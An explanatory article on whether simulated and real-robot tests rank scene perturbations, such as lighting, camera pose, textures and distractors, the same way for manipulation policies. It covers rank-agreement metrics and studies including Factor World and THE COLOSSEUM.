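# Do simulated and real robots agree on which perturbations hurt a manipulation policy most?

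## What is compared, and how agreement between two rankings is measured

A robot manipulation policy is a learned program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of an arm and a gripper. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks trained first on images and text, then on recordings of robots at work. One attempt at a task is a rollout, and a policy's success rate is the share of its rollouts that end with the task done. Some researchers also give partial credit. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) splits the job of putting an object into a container into five stages, from reaching the object to having it inside, and scores a rollout by its task progression, the share of stages it completes in order. Task progression can change much less than the success rate. If something prevents only the last stage, a policy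 that used to finish every time loses all of its success but only a fifth of its task progression.

Policies often fail when the scene differs from the scenes in their training data, and some differences lower success far more than others. Researchers find out which by changing one property of the scene, called a perturbation factor, while keeping the task the same. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) lists five common factors: the placement of objects, the number of other objects around the target (distractors), the textures of objects and background, the lighting, and the camera's pose (its position and angle). In the hardware tests for *RoboSnap* (2026), the experimenters moved the object about 10 cm, put cubes and fruit on the table, switched off the room light, spread a tablecloth, moved the camera to another fixed viewpoint, and started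 the arm from a different position. They made each change separately and kept the instruction and target object the same. A policy's sensitivity to a factor is how much success it loses when that factor changes, and sorting the factors by sensitivity gives a factor ranking.

Studies use the same factor name for different changes. "Camera pose" meant a second fixed viewpoint in *RoboSnap*, a turn of the robot's head for Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, and random shifts of an external camera for Sedlacek and colleagues. A factor ranking also holds only for the severities (sizes of change) used to produce it. Moving a camera by a centimetre may do less harm than darkening the room, but moving it to the far side of the table probably does more.

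*RoboLab* (2026) varied light intensity by a factor of 500 in simulation, and the policies still succeeded in 90 to 100% of rollouts. New backgrounds and table textures lowered success by less than 5%, but success depended heavily on the wrist camera staying close to its usual pose. This ranking of factors is usable if a physical robot would produce the same one, which only studies that make matching changes in simulation and the real world can show.

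### The price of testing on hardware

On a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene after every rollout. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports that 180 rollouts over 18 tasks took 202 minutes, or about 1.1 minutes each, in a well-organised setup with a standard reset procedure. At that pace, testing one policy on four tasks under a baseline and five factors, with 50 rollouts per condition on each task, would require 1,200 rollouts and more than 22 hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to rehang lights or recalibrate cameras.

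The number of rollouts needed grows faster when factors vary together. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied three factors (121 object positions on a grid, three table heights and three camera viewpoints), which gave hundreds of workable configurations per task. Their experiments on three tasks used 2,331 real rollouts. They report that fewer than 15 per task is usual, while *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives 20 to 30 as typical for comparing policies. With 20 rollouts, one lucky grasp changes the success rate by five percentage points.

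Switching between setups also takes effort. In one of its cost models, *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) assigns 0.5 units to running a rollout, 1 to changing the task and 3 to changing the robot. Finishing all the rollouts under one setup before starting the next reduces switching, but it ties each factor to a time of day. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) warns that sunlight, backgrounds and object placements easily shift during an evaluation without anyone noticing. If the sunlight changes while a tablecloth is being tested, the measured harm from the tablecloth will include any harm from the change in light.

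Some factors are studied only in simulation. Xie and colleagues changed table textures on their real robot by covering the work surface with patterned paper, but they varied the table's position and height only in simulation because moving the real table was impractical. Such changes are practical in simulation, which can also be faster. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot setups. On a single consumer graphics card, one of its environments runs about seven times faster than the real evaluation.

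### Three orders that one correlation can mix up

A study with several policies, tasks and factors produces two tables of success rates, one simulated and one real. The tables can agree or disagree on each of three rankings: factors by how much they harm a given policy, policies by how well they perform under a given factor, and tasks by how difficult they are under a given factor. A team deciding which training data to collect next needs the ranking of factors, and a team deciding which policy to deploy needs the ranking of policies. Simulation is seldom needed to rank tasks, since most people would guess that inserting a peg is harder than picking up a block.

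The table below uses invented numbers to show the success rates, in percent, of two policies, P and Q, on two tasks under two factors, first on a real robot and then in three simulators. In each setting, a policy has only one unperturbed success rate on a given task, so the factor that lowers that rate more is the more harmful one.

| Policy | Factor | Task | Real | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
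|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Lighting | Pick | 90 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| P | Lighting | Insert | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| P | Camera | Pick | 80 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| P | Camera | Insert | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Q | Lighting | Pick | 70 | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| Q | Lighting | Insert | 20 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Q | Camera | Pick | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Q | Camera | Insert | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Pearson correlation with real | | | | 0.93 | 0.73 | −0.67 |

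On the real robot, the camera change hurts more than the lighting change for both policies and on both tasks. Simulator A reverses this order in every case. Simulator B orders the two factors (camera and lighting) correctly but reverses the policies, and Simulator C reverses only the tasks. Simulator A has the highest correlation with the real results even though it is the only one that gets the factor order wrong. This happens because a correlation over all eight rows mostly reflects the largest differences, and in the real results the tasks are 50 points apart, the policies 20 and the factors 10.

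Computing the correlation separately for each factor does not help. A correlation does not change when every simulated result shifts by the same amount, but such shifts can change the order of the factors. Simulator A is exactly 10 points too low in all four lighting rows and exactly 10 points too high in all four camera rows, yet its correlation with the real robot is 1 within each group. The factor ranking can therefore be completely reversed even when the correlation is perfect under every factor. Results close to the line where simulated and real scores are equal are much better evidence that the rankings agree, because large shifts would move them off it.

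Viola (2026) gives similar examples with policies and tasks in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*. Two invented evaluators have the same correlation with reality, 0.954, but one picks the best policy on two of three tasks and the other on none. A third orders the policies correctly on every task but gives its highest average score to the worst policy, because its scores are at a different level for each task.

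*MANIGUARD* (2026) shows the same split. It tested three policies in matched simulated and physical scenes, with 30 rollouts for each combination of policy and scene condition. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the robot in all four conditions. But the rate of safety violations, measured over the same twelve combinations, had a correlation of only 0.09 between the two settings.

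The meaning of a published correlation depends on what it compares. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real results on picking tasks, and *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks. Both papers compare policies, so their results are good evidence that a simulator can identify the better policy, but not that it can tell whether a change in camera angle hurts a policy more than a change in lighting. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 pairs of method and task into one correlation, on the argument that pooling gives a more reliable estimate. The extra points do make the estimate steadier, but it then mixes differences between methods with differences between tasks, and much of the agreement can come from some tasks being easier than others.

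Among the studies that perturb the scene, Sedlacek and colleagues calculate a separate correlation for each factor, across policies and tasks. Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, also calculate one per factor, using individual runs on four tasks. Li and colleagues calculate theirs across factors within one policy, which is the version that bears directly on the order of factors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses separate statistics for the ranking of policies and for sensitivity to perturbations.

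### The same policy twice, or a pair of twins

The studies also differ in which policies they compare. Li and colleagues and Sedlacek and colleagues use a same-policy design, in which one policy, usually trained on real data, runs both on the robot and in simulation. Pumacay and colleagues use a twin-policy design, in which one policy is trained in simulation and another of the same kind is trained on real data, and each is tested in its own setting. They trained two copies of PerAct, a policy that reads the scene as a three-dimensional grid. One copy learned from simulated demonstrations of four tasks, and the other from five real demonstrations of each. Xie and colleagues' comparison is even less controlled, because their real and simulated policies differ in architecture, training data and tasks.

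The same-policy design most directly addresses a developer who wants to know what will make a finished policy fail. A simulator is useful for this if the policy, with the same weights, has the same weak points in simulation and on the real robot. Because the policy is constant, any disagreement has to come from differences in rendering, physics, or robot control, or from perturbations that only look alike. The design's weakness is that rendered images are already a disturbance to a policy trained on real ones. The policy's success rate in simulation may therefore be low even without added perturbations, and a low success rate can't fall much further under any factor.

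Twins avoid that problem because each is tested in the setting it was trained in. If the factor ranking is the same for both, it probably reflects the method and the task in general, and a benchmark designer can reasonably hope that it carries over to other policies of the same type. A disagreement is hard to interpret, because it may come from the simulator or from a difference between the two sets of demonstrations, such as more varied lighting in one of them. Agreement between twins also doesn't show that simulator results can be trusted for a policy trained on real data, because the comparison does not include that test. Some studies fall between using twins and using the same policy in both settings. They fine-tune a policy on simulated demonstrations, then compare its results in simulation with the original policy's results on the robot.

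### How much a factor hurts

Write S(base) for a policy's success rate in the unchanged scene and S(f) for its success rate under factor f. The simplest measure of sensitivity is the absolute drop,

S(base) − S(f).

Xie and colleagues call this the generalization gap. Li and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign, averaged over two versions of each change, such as two new table textures.

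The relative drop divides by the starting point,

(S(base) − S(f)) / S(base),

so that a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 20% to 10% both count as a loss of one half. Pumacay and colleagues rank policies by this percentage change. It has no value when the baseline is zero, and it is jumpy when the baseline is close to zero.

For one policy on one task, absolute and relative drops give the same ranking, because dividing every absolute drop by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The two rankings can differ when drops are averaged over policies or tasks with different baselines, as they are in most published factor rankings.

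A third measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), comes from Sedlacek and colleagues. With M policies and T tasks,

RMSD(f) = √( (1/MT) · Σ [S(m,t,f) − S(m,t,base)]² ),

where the sum runs over every policy m and task t. They apply it to task progression, but the formula works for success rates as well. Squaring removes the sign. If a factor costs 20 points on one task and adds 20 on another, the average drop is zero and the RMSD is 20 points, exactly as if it had cost 20 on both. This is more than a curiosity, since in their simulated tests a changed viewpoint sometimes improved the scores of two of their three policies. RMSD measures how much a factor matters, which is not quite the same as how much it hurts. Chance variation between rollouts can also only push it up on average, where in a plain average of drops the ups and downs tend to cancel.

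*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* uses min-max normalised sensitivity, which ignores the baseline altogether:

I(f) = (max S − S(f)) / (max S − min S).

Here max S and min S are the policy's highest and lowest success rates among the perturbed conditions, so the least harmful factor always gets 0 and the most harmful always gets 1. This scaling makes it easy to compare the shapes of two profiles when one setting is harder than the other, but it discards the size of the effect. Success rates between 78% and 80% are spread over the same 0-to-1 range as rates between 10% and 80%, although the differences in the narrower range may well be noise. The scaling also makes high correlations easier to get. With four factors, if a policy's least and most harmful factors are the same in simulation as on the real robot, half of its values match exactly.

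A second invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Policy P succeeds in 90% of rollouts without perturbation, 60% under new lighting and 80% with a moved camera. Policy Q succeeds in 20% without perturbation, 20% under new lighting and 5% with the moved camera.

| Measure, over P and Q together | Lighting | Camera | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute drop | 15 points | 12.5 points | Lighting |
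| Average of the two relative drops | 17% | 43% | Camera |
| Relative drop of the averaged success rates | 27% | 23% | Lighting |
| RMSD | 21 points | 13 points | Lighting |
| Average min-max sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

Averaging the relative drops ranks the camera first because Q's loss of 15 points out of 20 counts as 75%. Averaging the success rates before calculating the relative drop ranks lighting first again. Each calculation is valid, but a simulator and a robot nearly always give a policy different baseline success rates, so part of any disagreement about factors may come from the choice of calculation. Comparing one study's absolute drops with another's relative drops can also be misleading.

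### How well two rankings agree

Let x₁ to xₙ be the drops on the real robot for n factors, and y₁ to yₙ the drops in the simulator, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

The correlation r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope, so a simulator that halves every drop still has an r of 1. When R² measures the fit of the best straight line, it is the square of r. An R² of 0.61 therefore corresponds to an r of 0.78 or −0.78. Because squaring removes the sign, a simulator whose points lie on a falling straight line also has an R² of 1, even though it ranks the perturbations in reverse order.

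The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between factor i's two ranks. It takes only a few values when n is small. Five factors have 120 possible orders, of which five give a ρ of 0.9 or more, so a simulator that shuffled the factors at random would reach 0.9 about once in 24 tries.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced with SIMPLER, weighs each mistake by what is at stake. For a pair of factors in the wrong order, the violation is their real difference |xᵢ − xⱼ|; for a pair in the right order it is zero. Each factor then gets its largest violation, and the MMRV is the average of these:

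MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j).

A score of zero means the two rankings agree perfectly. Li and colleagues designed the metric for policies, to avoid problems with both Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson drops when the relation between simulated and real performance is curved, even if the order is correct, and it is unstable when all the policies perform about equally well. Spearman uses only ranks, so swapping two nearly equal policies can lower it as much as swapping two that perform very differently. The formula works equally well with factors in place of policies.

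Here are five factors, one policy and two more invented simulators. The entries are absolute drops in percentage points.

| Factor | Real | Simulator D | Simulator E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Distractors | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Texture | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Object pose | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Camera pose | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Pearson r | | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| R² | | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Spearman ρ | | 0.00 | 0.90 |
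| MMRV | | 0.08 | 0.22 |

For simulator D, the real ranks, from least to most harmful, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the simulated ranks are 4, 3, 2, 1, 5. The differences are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0, and their squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. For Pearson's r, both columns average 22. The real deviations from that average are −18, −14, −10, −6 and 48, and the simulated ones are −6, −10, −14, −18 and 48. Their products add up to 2,800, and the squares in each column add up to 2,960, so r = 2,800/2,960 = 0.95. Camera pose accounts for 2,304 of the 2,800, and without it the correlation across the other four factors is exactly −1.

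One very harmful factor therefore makes the correlation look excellent even though the simulator reverses the order of all the other factors. This pattern is plausible, since Liao and colleagues note that policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and to the starting positions of robot and objects than to lighting and background texture. Readers who see a high Pearson correlation across factors should check how much of it remains without the most harmful factor.

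Simulator D's errors look milder under MMRV. Lighting and object pose are in the wrong order and lie 12 points apart, so each has a largest violation of 12. Distractors and texture have 8 each, and camera pose has none. The average is 40/5 = 8 points, or 0.08. The score is low because the four misplaced factors are close together, and with 50 rollouts per condition, a four-point gap is a difference of two rollouts. For the same reason, a low MMRV is weak evidence of agreement when every factor is mild. If the real drops span only 10 points, even a complete reversal of the ranking cannot push the MMRV above 0.10.

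Simulator E ranks the factors correctly except that it puts object pose above camera pose. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.90. But those two factors are 54 points apart on the real robot, and each carries that violation, so the MMRV is 108/5 = 21.6 points. A developer who trusted simulator E would collect data with varied object positions, even though camera changes hurt the policy most. E has a much higher Spearman correlation than D, but only D correctly identifies the worst factor.

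MMRV does limit that error. Suppose the simulator's worst factor is not the real worst one, and the two differ by g on the robot. Both then have a largest violation of at least g, so the MMRV is at least 2g/n, and g is at most n/2 times the MMRV. Viola proves this bound for choosing among policies, provided the simulator's top choice is not tied, and the same argument applies to factors. For simulator E, the bound is 5/2 × 21.6 = 54 points, which exactly equals the real error. Correlations give much weaker guarantees. With five candidates, a Pearson correlation of about 0.71 or lower is compatible with an error of any size, and ruling out a loss of more than five points requires a correlation of about 0.9995. These are worst cases, and a typical simulator will do better. Viola recommends publishing the complete simulated and real tables, with the number of trials behind each real entry, so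 that readers can work out the risk for their own decision.

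## Factor World and a Google mobile robot

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2022) introduced a policy for a mobile robot that Google was using in office kitchens. The policy takes the last six camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements of the arm and the wheeled base. New kitchen countertops hurt it more than new distractors did, but Xie et al. (2023) pointed out that a new countertop can differ in height as well as appearance, so it was unclear which had caused the harm. To separate such factors, they tested RT-1 on the real robot and much smaller policies in a simulator. They reported that the factors' order of difficulty was "consistent across simulation and our real robot setup".

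### Coloured lamps and patterned paper

The robot had one arm with seven joints, a two-fingered gripper, and cameras in its head. It used the top of a cabinet as its table, and an acrylic wall separated this workspace from the office behind it. In each rollout it had to pick up a named object, such as a Pepsi can or a bag of crisps, from among several others. The training data contained more than 115,000 human demonstrations, covering 13 skills, over 100 objects, three tables and three locations. Only 35.2% came from the kind of scene used in the tests, and the rest showed other tasks, such as opening a fridge.

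Xie and colleagues made five kinds of change:

- Lighting: they shone bright LED lamps with coloured filters on the scene, which tinted it and cast new shadows.
- Distractors: they swapped the other objects on the table for new ones.
- Table texture: they covered the cabinet top with patterned paper.
- Background: they covered the acrylic wall with the same patterned paper.
- Camera pose: they turned the robot's head. They don't give the angle.

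Each factor had two or three new values, for example three different table coverings. The experimenters ran 12 rollouts for each value, two for each of six picking tasks, and shuffled the objects between the two. The success counts below are calculated from the published percentages and these rollout numbers. For the unchanged scene, 91.7% most likely means 11 successes out of 12.

| Condition | New values | Successes | Success rate | Drop (points) |
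|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | | 11 of 12 | 91.7% | |
| Background | 3 | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 2.8 |
| Lighting | 2 | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 8.3 |
| Distractors | 3 | 29 of 36 | 80.6% | 11.1 |
| Table texture | 3 | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 38.9 |
| Camera pose | 2 | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 45.8 |

The gap between distractors and table texture is 28 points, or ten rollouts out of 36. The differences on either side of that gap are much smaller. One more failure under new lighting would have put lighting below distractors, and two more successes with the turned head would have put the camera above table texture. The real data therefore support two groups of factors much better than they support a ranking of all five.

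The cleanest comparison is between table texture and background. The policy's performance fell by 3 points when patterned paper was put on the wall and by 39 points when the same paper was put on the table, so the pattern itself can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues later used the five drops as the real-world reference for SIMPLER. They list them under an RT-1 trained without image augmentation (random changes to the training images), but Xie and colleagues report them for the policy trained with both random crops and random colour changes.

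### One hundred new values per factor

For the simulated half of the study, Xie and colleagues built Factor World, which adds 11 adjustable factors to 19 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They ran the comparison on three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and pulling a door open. A scripted expert with access to the exact position of every object generated 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations per task. The team then used these to train small convolutional networks by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the network is trained to reproduce the expert's action for each image.

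The demonstrations came from between 5 and 100 training environments, which differed in table texture, lighting, camera position and other factors. To test a factor, the researchers drew 100 new values for it, left the rest of the environment as it was in training, and measured the absolute drop in success. They averaged the drops over the three tasks and five training runs per task. They used 81 texture images for training and another 81 for testing, and 100 distractor object models for training and another 70 for testing.

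Factor World also allowed changes that were impractical on the robot. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and new table positions (including height) were about as hard as new table textures. All of the performance drops shrank with more varied training data. The largest was about 40 points with 5 training environments, and every drop was below 10 points with 100.

### How consistent the order is

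Five factors appear in both the simulated and real-robot experiments. In both, table texture and camera are harder than background, distractors and lighting. The results agree, but five factors make for a weak test. There are only ten ways to pick two factors out of five, so a random ordering would put the same two at the harmful end one time in ten.

The order within the easy group differs between the simulator and the robot. Background was the easiest factor on the robot, but in Factor World it was harder than both distractors and lighting. Because of this disagreement, the Spearman correlation over the five factors is only 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how lighting ranks against distractors, and table texture against camera, in the simulator. A random order would reach at least 0.7 about one time in nine, and at least 0.5 more than one time in five.

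The MMRV looks much better, between 0.04 and 0.07, because the misplaced factors are close together on the robot. A team that used Factor World to decide what to fix first would have picked table texture or the camera, and the robot results would have supported that choice. The team would have been wrong about whether the office background or clutter on the table matters more, but the two differ by only 8 points on the robot. So "consistent" is fair for the two groups but too strong for the order as a whole, and Xie and colleagues note the exception for background in their results.

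The paper attributes this to the real training data, which had a lot of background variety relative to its variety in lighting and distractors. This is plausible, since the robot had collected data in three locations and on jobs far from the test cabinet. The paper does not test the explanation by removing only the background variety, but another of its experiments shows how strongly training data can affect robustness to a single factor. The researchers trained one RT-1 only on demonstrations from the test domain and another on the same number of demonstrations drawn from the whole dataset. The two did about equally well under most changes, but with new distractors the first succeeded in 75.0% of rollouts and the second in 44.4%. With the same robot, architecture and test objects, a different mix of data changed success under one factor by 31 points, which is more than the whole gap between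 the easy and hard groups in the main result.

Another, simpler possibility is that the two settings changed different parts of the scene. On their project page, Xie, Lee and colleagues list floor texture among the simulated factors but no wall, so "background" in Factor World may mean the floor around the table.

### What the two halves had in common

Little apart from the names of the factors.

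| | Real robot | Factor World |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Picking up six kinds of object | Moving a block (two tasks), opening a door |
| Policy | RT-1, trained on 13 skills | Small convolutional networks |
| Input | Six 300×300 images and an instruction | 84×84 images, gripper position and opening |
| Demonstrations | Over 115,000, by people | 1,000 or 2,000 per task, by a script |
| New lighting | Coloured lamps and new shadows | New light levels from one fixed range |
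| New camera pose | Head turned from the only angle in the data | Small shifts within the training range |

The camera row matters most. Every real demonstration had the same head orientation, so any turn of the head took RT-1 outside its training data, which Xie and colleagues give as the reason for the large drop. In Factor World, the training environments already had different camera positions, and the test positions came from the same range. The real-robot test therefore measured whether a policy copes with a kind of variation it has never seen, while the Factor World test measured whether it can interpolate between examples. Camera changes were hard in both tests, which suggests that camera pose is difficult for more than one reason, but neither result can be used to predict the other.

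Agreement despite these differences may reflect something general about learning from images. But because nothing was matched, we cannot tell how much of the agreement came from the choice of settings, such as the strength of the lamps.

Later simulated results show that the order of the harder factors also depends on the policy. *Theia*, which presents a network for turning images into features for robot policies, includes a rerun of Factor World's door-opening task with four such networks. In *Theia* (2024) each network gets 20 rollouts per factor:

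| Network | Lighting | Floor texture | Table texture | Camera pose | Table pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theia-B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| E-RADIO | 100% | 100% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| MVP-L | 100% | 100% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| R3M | 100% | 100% | 35% | 90% | 70% |

Every row uses the same simulator and task, but the most harmful of these five factors is table texture for R3M and table pose for MVP-L. The new camera pose never did more harm than the new table textures, whereas on the real robot the camera was the most harmful factor. Floor texture did no harm, which is closer to the real robot's result for background than to Factor World's.

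In tests of VLAs, by contrast, camera changes have hurt performance more than new table textures. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs or variants in simulation and counted new textures for tables and surroundings as one factor. All ten lost more from the camera change than from the texture change. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, lost 37 points from the camera change and 5 from the texture change. In *RoboLab*, π0.5, a VLA trained on real data, succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts with new table textures and 60% with a displaced wrist camera. Neither comparison includes matching changes on a real robot, but both give reason to doubt that the 39-point loss from patterned paper in 2023 is informative about current policies.

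### A rank depends on the range

Camera position varies continuously, unlike textures and distractors, which are either new or familiar. The main Factor World comparison used the narrowest of three ranges, in which each coordinate of the camera's and table's positions varied by up to 2.5 cm in either direction. (The simulated table measured 70 by 40 cm.) When Xie and colleagues widened the ranges to 5 cm and 7.5 cm for both training and testing, the drop in success roughly doubled for both camera and table position.

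A doubling is enough to change the ranking. Table position and table texture were about equally hard at the narrow setting, so at the wide setting table position would rank clearly above table texture, even though the policy's method and the textures were unchanged. The size of the head turn matters in the same way on the real robot. A turn small enough to reduce performance by only 10 points would have put camera pose in the easy group, and the paper would have reported that simulation and reality disagree about camera pose.

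When a factor can vary in size, experimenters comparing a simulator with a robot need to either match the change in physical units or measure several sizes in both settings and compare the curves. The 2023 study did neither for the camera, which it shifted by centimetres in simulation and turned by an unstated angle on the robot.

### Two changes at once

Xie and colleagues also tested whether changing two factors together hurts a policy more than changing only the more harmful one. In simulation, the two success rates differed by less than 6% for 16 of the 21 pairs of factors. Some pairs, including new lighting with new distractors, were slightly easier than the harder factor alone. On the robot, success was 52.8% with new table textures alone, 55.6% with new textures and backgrounds, and 50.0% with new textures and distractors. They concluded that researchers can study the factors separately.

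The robot results are weaker support for this than they look. Suppose the two factors act independently, so that new distractors remove the same share of successes whatever the table looks like. The expected success rate with both changes is then

0.528 × 0.806 / 0.917 = 0.46,

or about 17 successes in 36 rollouts. The robot had 18. With the background in place of the distractors, the expected number is about 18 and the robot had 20. The partner factor was so mild in both cases that "no extra harm" and "independent harm" predict almost the same result. Table texture together with a new camera pose would have been a much better test, but they did not try that pair on the robot.

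Later simulated work suggests the opposite. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each single change and each pair from a set of six, and found that pairs consistently did more harm than they would if the changes acted independently. The studies use different baselines, but this doesn't explain the conflict, because if a pair is no worse than its harder member, performance can't fall below the independence prediction unless one of the changes helps on its own. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 VLAs on selected combinations, and the average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of perturbation to 2.9 with three. The Factor World networks were far smaller and the changes they faced were often milder, so the results may all be correct for their own settings. For current VLAs, though, a ranking of single factors is probably a poor guide to what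 happens when several change at once, such as camera position and lighting.

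## THE COLOSSEUM: 3D-printed copies of simulated tasks

A year after Xie and colleagues' loosely matched comparison, Pumacay and colleagues used the same model of arm, the same four tasks and the same type of policy in simulation and on hardware, with 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. They report an average R² of 0.614 between simulated and real results, and conclude that their simulator gives reliable insight into how a policy will generalise on hardware. But this R² measures whether the same tasks are hard in both settings, and it gives almost no information about which perturbations hurt the policy most.

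### The benchmark in simulation

THE COLOSSEUM uses 20 tasks, ranging from closing a laptop lid to emptying a dishwasher, from RLBench, a collection of 100 simulated tasks for a robot arm. It varies the colour, texture and size of both the object the robot handles (such as a wine bottle) and the object that receives it (such as a rack). It also varies the colour of the lighting, the colour and texture of the table, the texture of the walls, distractor objects and camera pose. Pumacay and colleagues included these 12 factors in the first version and later added friction and mass.

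*THE COLOSSEUM* tested five policies. PerAct and RVT use depth images to process the scene in three dimensions. Two simpler policies add a small action network to a pretrained image network, R3M or MVP. VoxPoser plans with large pretrained models and gets no training on the tasks, while the other four were trained on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task. Each policy had 25 rollouts for every combination of task and factor. Single factors lowered success by 30 to 50%, and all of them together lowered it by at least 75%. The paper reports that distractors, the colour of the handled object and lighting did the most harm, although changes in brightness did almost no harm in *RoboLab*'s later simulated tests.

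This ranking depends heavily on the policy. When the published results are averaged over the 20 tasks, the R3M policy succeeded in only 2.9% of unperturbed rollouts and the MVP policy in 3.4%, so perturbations could not lower their success much further. VoxPoser succeeded on just two tasks. PerAct (34.5%) and RVT (43.6%) succeeded often enough for larger drops to be possible, but different factors hurt them. Among the seven factors that apply to every task, new table textures hurt PerAct most, lowering its success to 23.2%. The same textures did not lower RVT's success (45.2%), but distractors cut it to 18.8%.

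Researchers still use the benchmark, and newer policies have changed the results again. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) reports that RVT's successor, RVT-2, succeeds in 60.8% of rollouts with distractors. Tasks remain very hard when every perturbation is applied at once. The policy in *Hyperbolic Multiview Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) roughly doubled the best earlier result in its comparison, but only from 5.3% to 11.2%.

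### Rebuilding the factors by hand

Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of the tasks in the real world: putting a square ring on a peg, sliding a block to a target, scooping up a cube with a spatula, and placing a chess piece. They used a Franka Panda arm, the model that RLBench simulates, and a single depth camera facing the robot. The table shows how they reproduced each factor and how closely the simulated and real results matched. A blank means the paper gives no figure.

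| Factor | In the simulator | On the robot | Gap in success | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handled object: colour | 20 colours | Red or blue plastic | | 0.46–0.52 |
| Handled object: texture | 213 textures | Two printed textures | Under 5% | |
| Handled object: size | A range for each task, often 0.75 to 1.25 times | Printed 20% smaller or larger | | |
| Receiving object: colour | 20 colours | Red or blue plastic | | 0.74–0.94 |
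| Receiving object: texture | 213 textures | Two printed textures | | 0.74–0.94 |
| Receiving object: size | A range for each task | Printed 20% smaller or larger | | 0.74–0.94 |
| Table colour | 20 colours | Two coverings | Under 5% | 0.94 |
| Table texture | 213 textures | Two coverings | Under 5% | 0.46–0.52 |
| Background texture | 213 textures | Two coverings | | 0.74–0.94 |
| Lighting | Random colour for three lights | One colour-changing spotlight | Under 5% | 0.74–0.94 |
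| Distractors | Drawn from 78 object models | Extra objects on the table | Under 5% | 0.74–0.94 |
| Camera pose | Three cameras, each shifted and turned slightly | Front camera at two new spots | | 0.46–0.52 |
| Friction | Coefficient of 0.75 to 1.0 | None described | | |
| Mass | A range for each task | None described | | |

Pumacay and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test more than two real alternatives per factor. This limit matters most for colours and textures, which have no natural scale. The real result for object colour is the harm done by red and blue plastic, and a different pair of colours could have given a very different number. They also had trouble reproducing object positions, orientations and the way the task was carried out, both in the demonstrations and in the tests. The tasks also differed slightly. In the simulated peg task, the instruction names the target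 pole by colour, while on the real robot the target was always the rightmost pole.

The change in camera pose is milder here than in most other studies. PerAct works on a three-dimensional grid, which it builds from the depth image using the camera's known position, and the experimenters recalibrated the camera at each new spot. The policy therefore received the correct new position, and the main change was in which surfaces the camera could see. RT-1 received no such correction when Google's robot turned its head, so PerAct's tolerance of camera changes probably doesn't carry over to policies that work directly on ordinary images.

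### The twins' results

For the PerAct twin trained on real data, people recorded the five demonstrations of each task with a handheld virtual-reality controller. Each twin had 10 rollouts in each of three runs for every combination of task and factor, or 120 rollouts for a factor that applies to all four tasks.

In the unchanged scene, the twins' success rates differed by 6.67%, or 8 rollouts in 120, so both had similar room to fall under perturbation. The gap was under 5% for five factors (the texture of the handled object, lighting, table colour, table texture and distractors). THE COLOSSEUM suggests that larger gaps for other factors may come from differences in how people and the simulator's scripts marked key positions in demonstrations, from physical contact, and from the look of the training scenes.

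These small gaps are the paper's best evidence about factor order. If the simulated and real success rates are within 5 points of each other for each of two factors, and the two factors are more than 10 points apart in simulation, they must be in the same order on the robot. But the paper plots the twins' success rates without printing the values, so readers can't reliably tell which pairs of factors meet this condition.

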